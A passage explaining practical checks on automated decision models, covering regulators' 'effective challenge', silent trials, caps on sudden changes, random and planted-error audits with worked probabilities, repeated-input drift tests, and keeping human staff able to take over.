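In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American bank regulators asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and can get changes made. They said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. They also asked banks to test their models against actual outcomes and keep track of overrides. If staff override a model often, or their overrides consistently improve its results, the bank should consider rebuilding the model.

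### Checks that do not rely on spotting single errors

An organisation can catch many faults without relying on a reviewer to spot them case by case. One way is to run the model alongside the operators before it makes any decisions. The system records the model's answer to each case but shows it to no one, and the operators' decisions stand. Comparing the model's answers with those decisions afterwards can expose broken data feeds, wrong units and kinds of cases that the model handles badly. Where they disagree, someone still has to find out which was right.

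A silent trial does not show how operators will behave once they can see the model's answers. An organisation also learns little from it if conditions change afterwards, as they did when HMRC expanded its pilot.

Limits on sudden changes reduce the damage from faults that get through. The number of wrong decisions before anyone notices is roughly

decisions per week × share that are wrong × weeks until someone notices.

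If a quarter of decisions are wrong and complaints take four weeks to arrive, a programme that handles 200 cases a week makes 200 mistakes before the first complaint, and one that handles 5,000 a week makes 5,000. A cap on how far a price can move in a week, like Zalando's, limits the size of each mistake rather than the number. Caps also slow down correct responses to real changes, so someone needs the authority to lift them. Counting how often a cap takes effect is useful because a sudden jump from the usual 1% of price changes to 20% means that either the market or the model has changed.

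Random audits can find errors that trigger no flag and no complaint. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. When the organisation suspects that errors are concentrated in a particular group, such as people who travel by ferry, a separate sample from that group means fewer decisions to check than a larger overall sample.

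Auditors also have to recognise an error when they see it. An organisation can measure how often they do by planting errors in the sample and removing them before they affect anyone. Suppose the auditors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 30 real ones. The sample then probably contained about 50 real errors, and the auditors missed about 20 of them. This estimate is rough, because catching 12 of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. It also assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

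A repeated-input test gives the model the same few dozen cases every day to check whether the model itself has changed. If a language model normally changes 2% of its answers, a test of 50 cases will show one change a day on average. Five or more changes should occur by chance on only about one day in 300, so they are worth investigating. The test can detect a software fault or a replaced model within a day, but it can't detect changes in the world, because its cases stay the same.

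Finally, being able to stop a model helps little if nobody can take over its work. The imaginary insurer's underwriters review a tenth of its policies, so if the model stopped, they would have time to price only about a tenth, and nearly 250 policies a day would pile up. The insurer could go back to an earlier version of the model, use a simple formula with equal weights, or postpone the policies that can wait. An ambulance service cannot postpone its calls, so it needs enough trained dispatchers on every shift to work without the model.

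Those people also need to stay in practice. The insurer's underwriters stay in practice because they set their own price before they see the model's. Where reviewers see the model's answer first, the organisation would have to set aside some cases for them to decide without it. It could choose those cases at random and also use the reviewers' decisions to audit the model.
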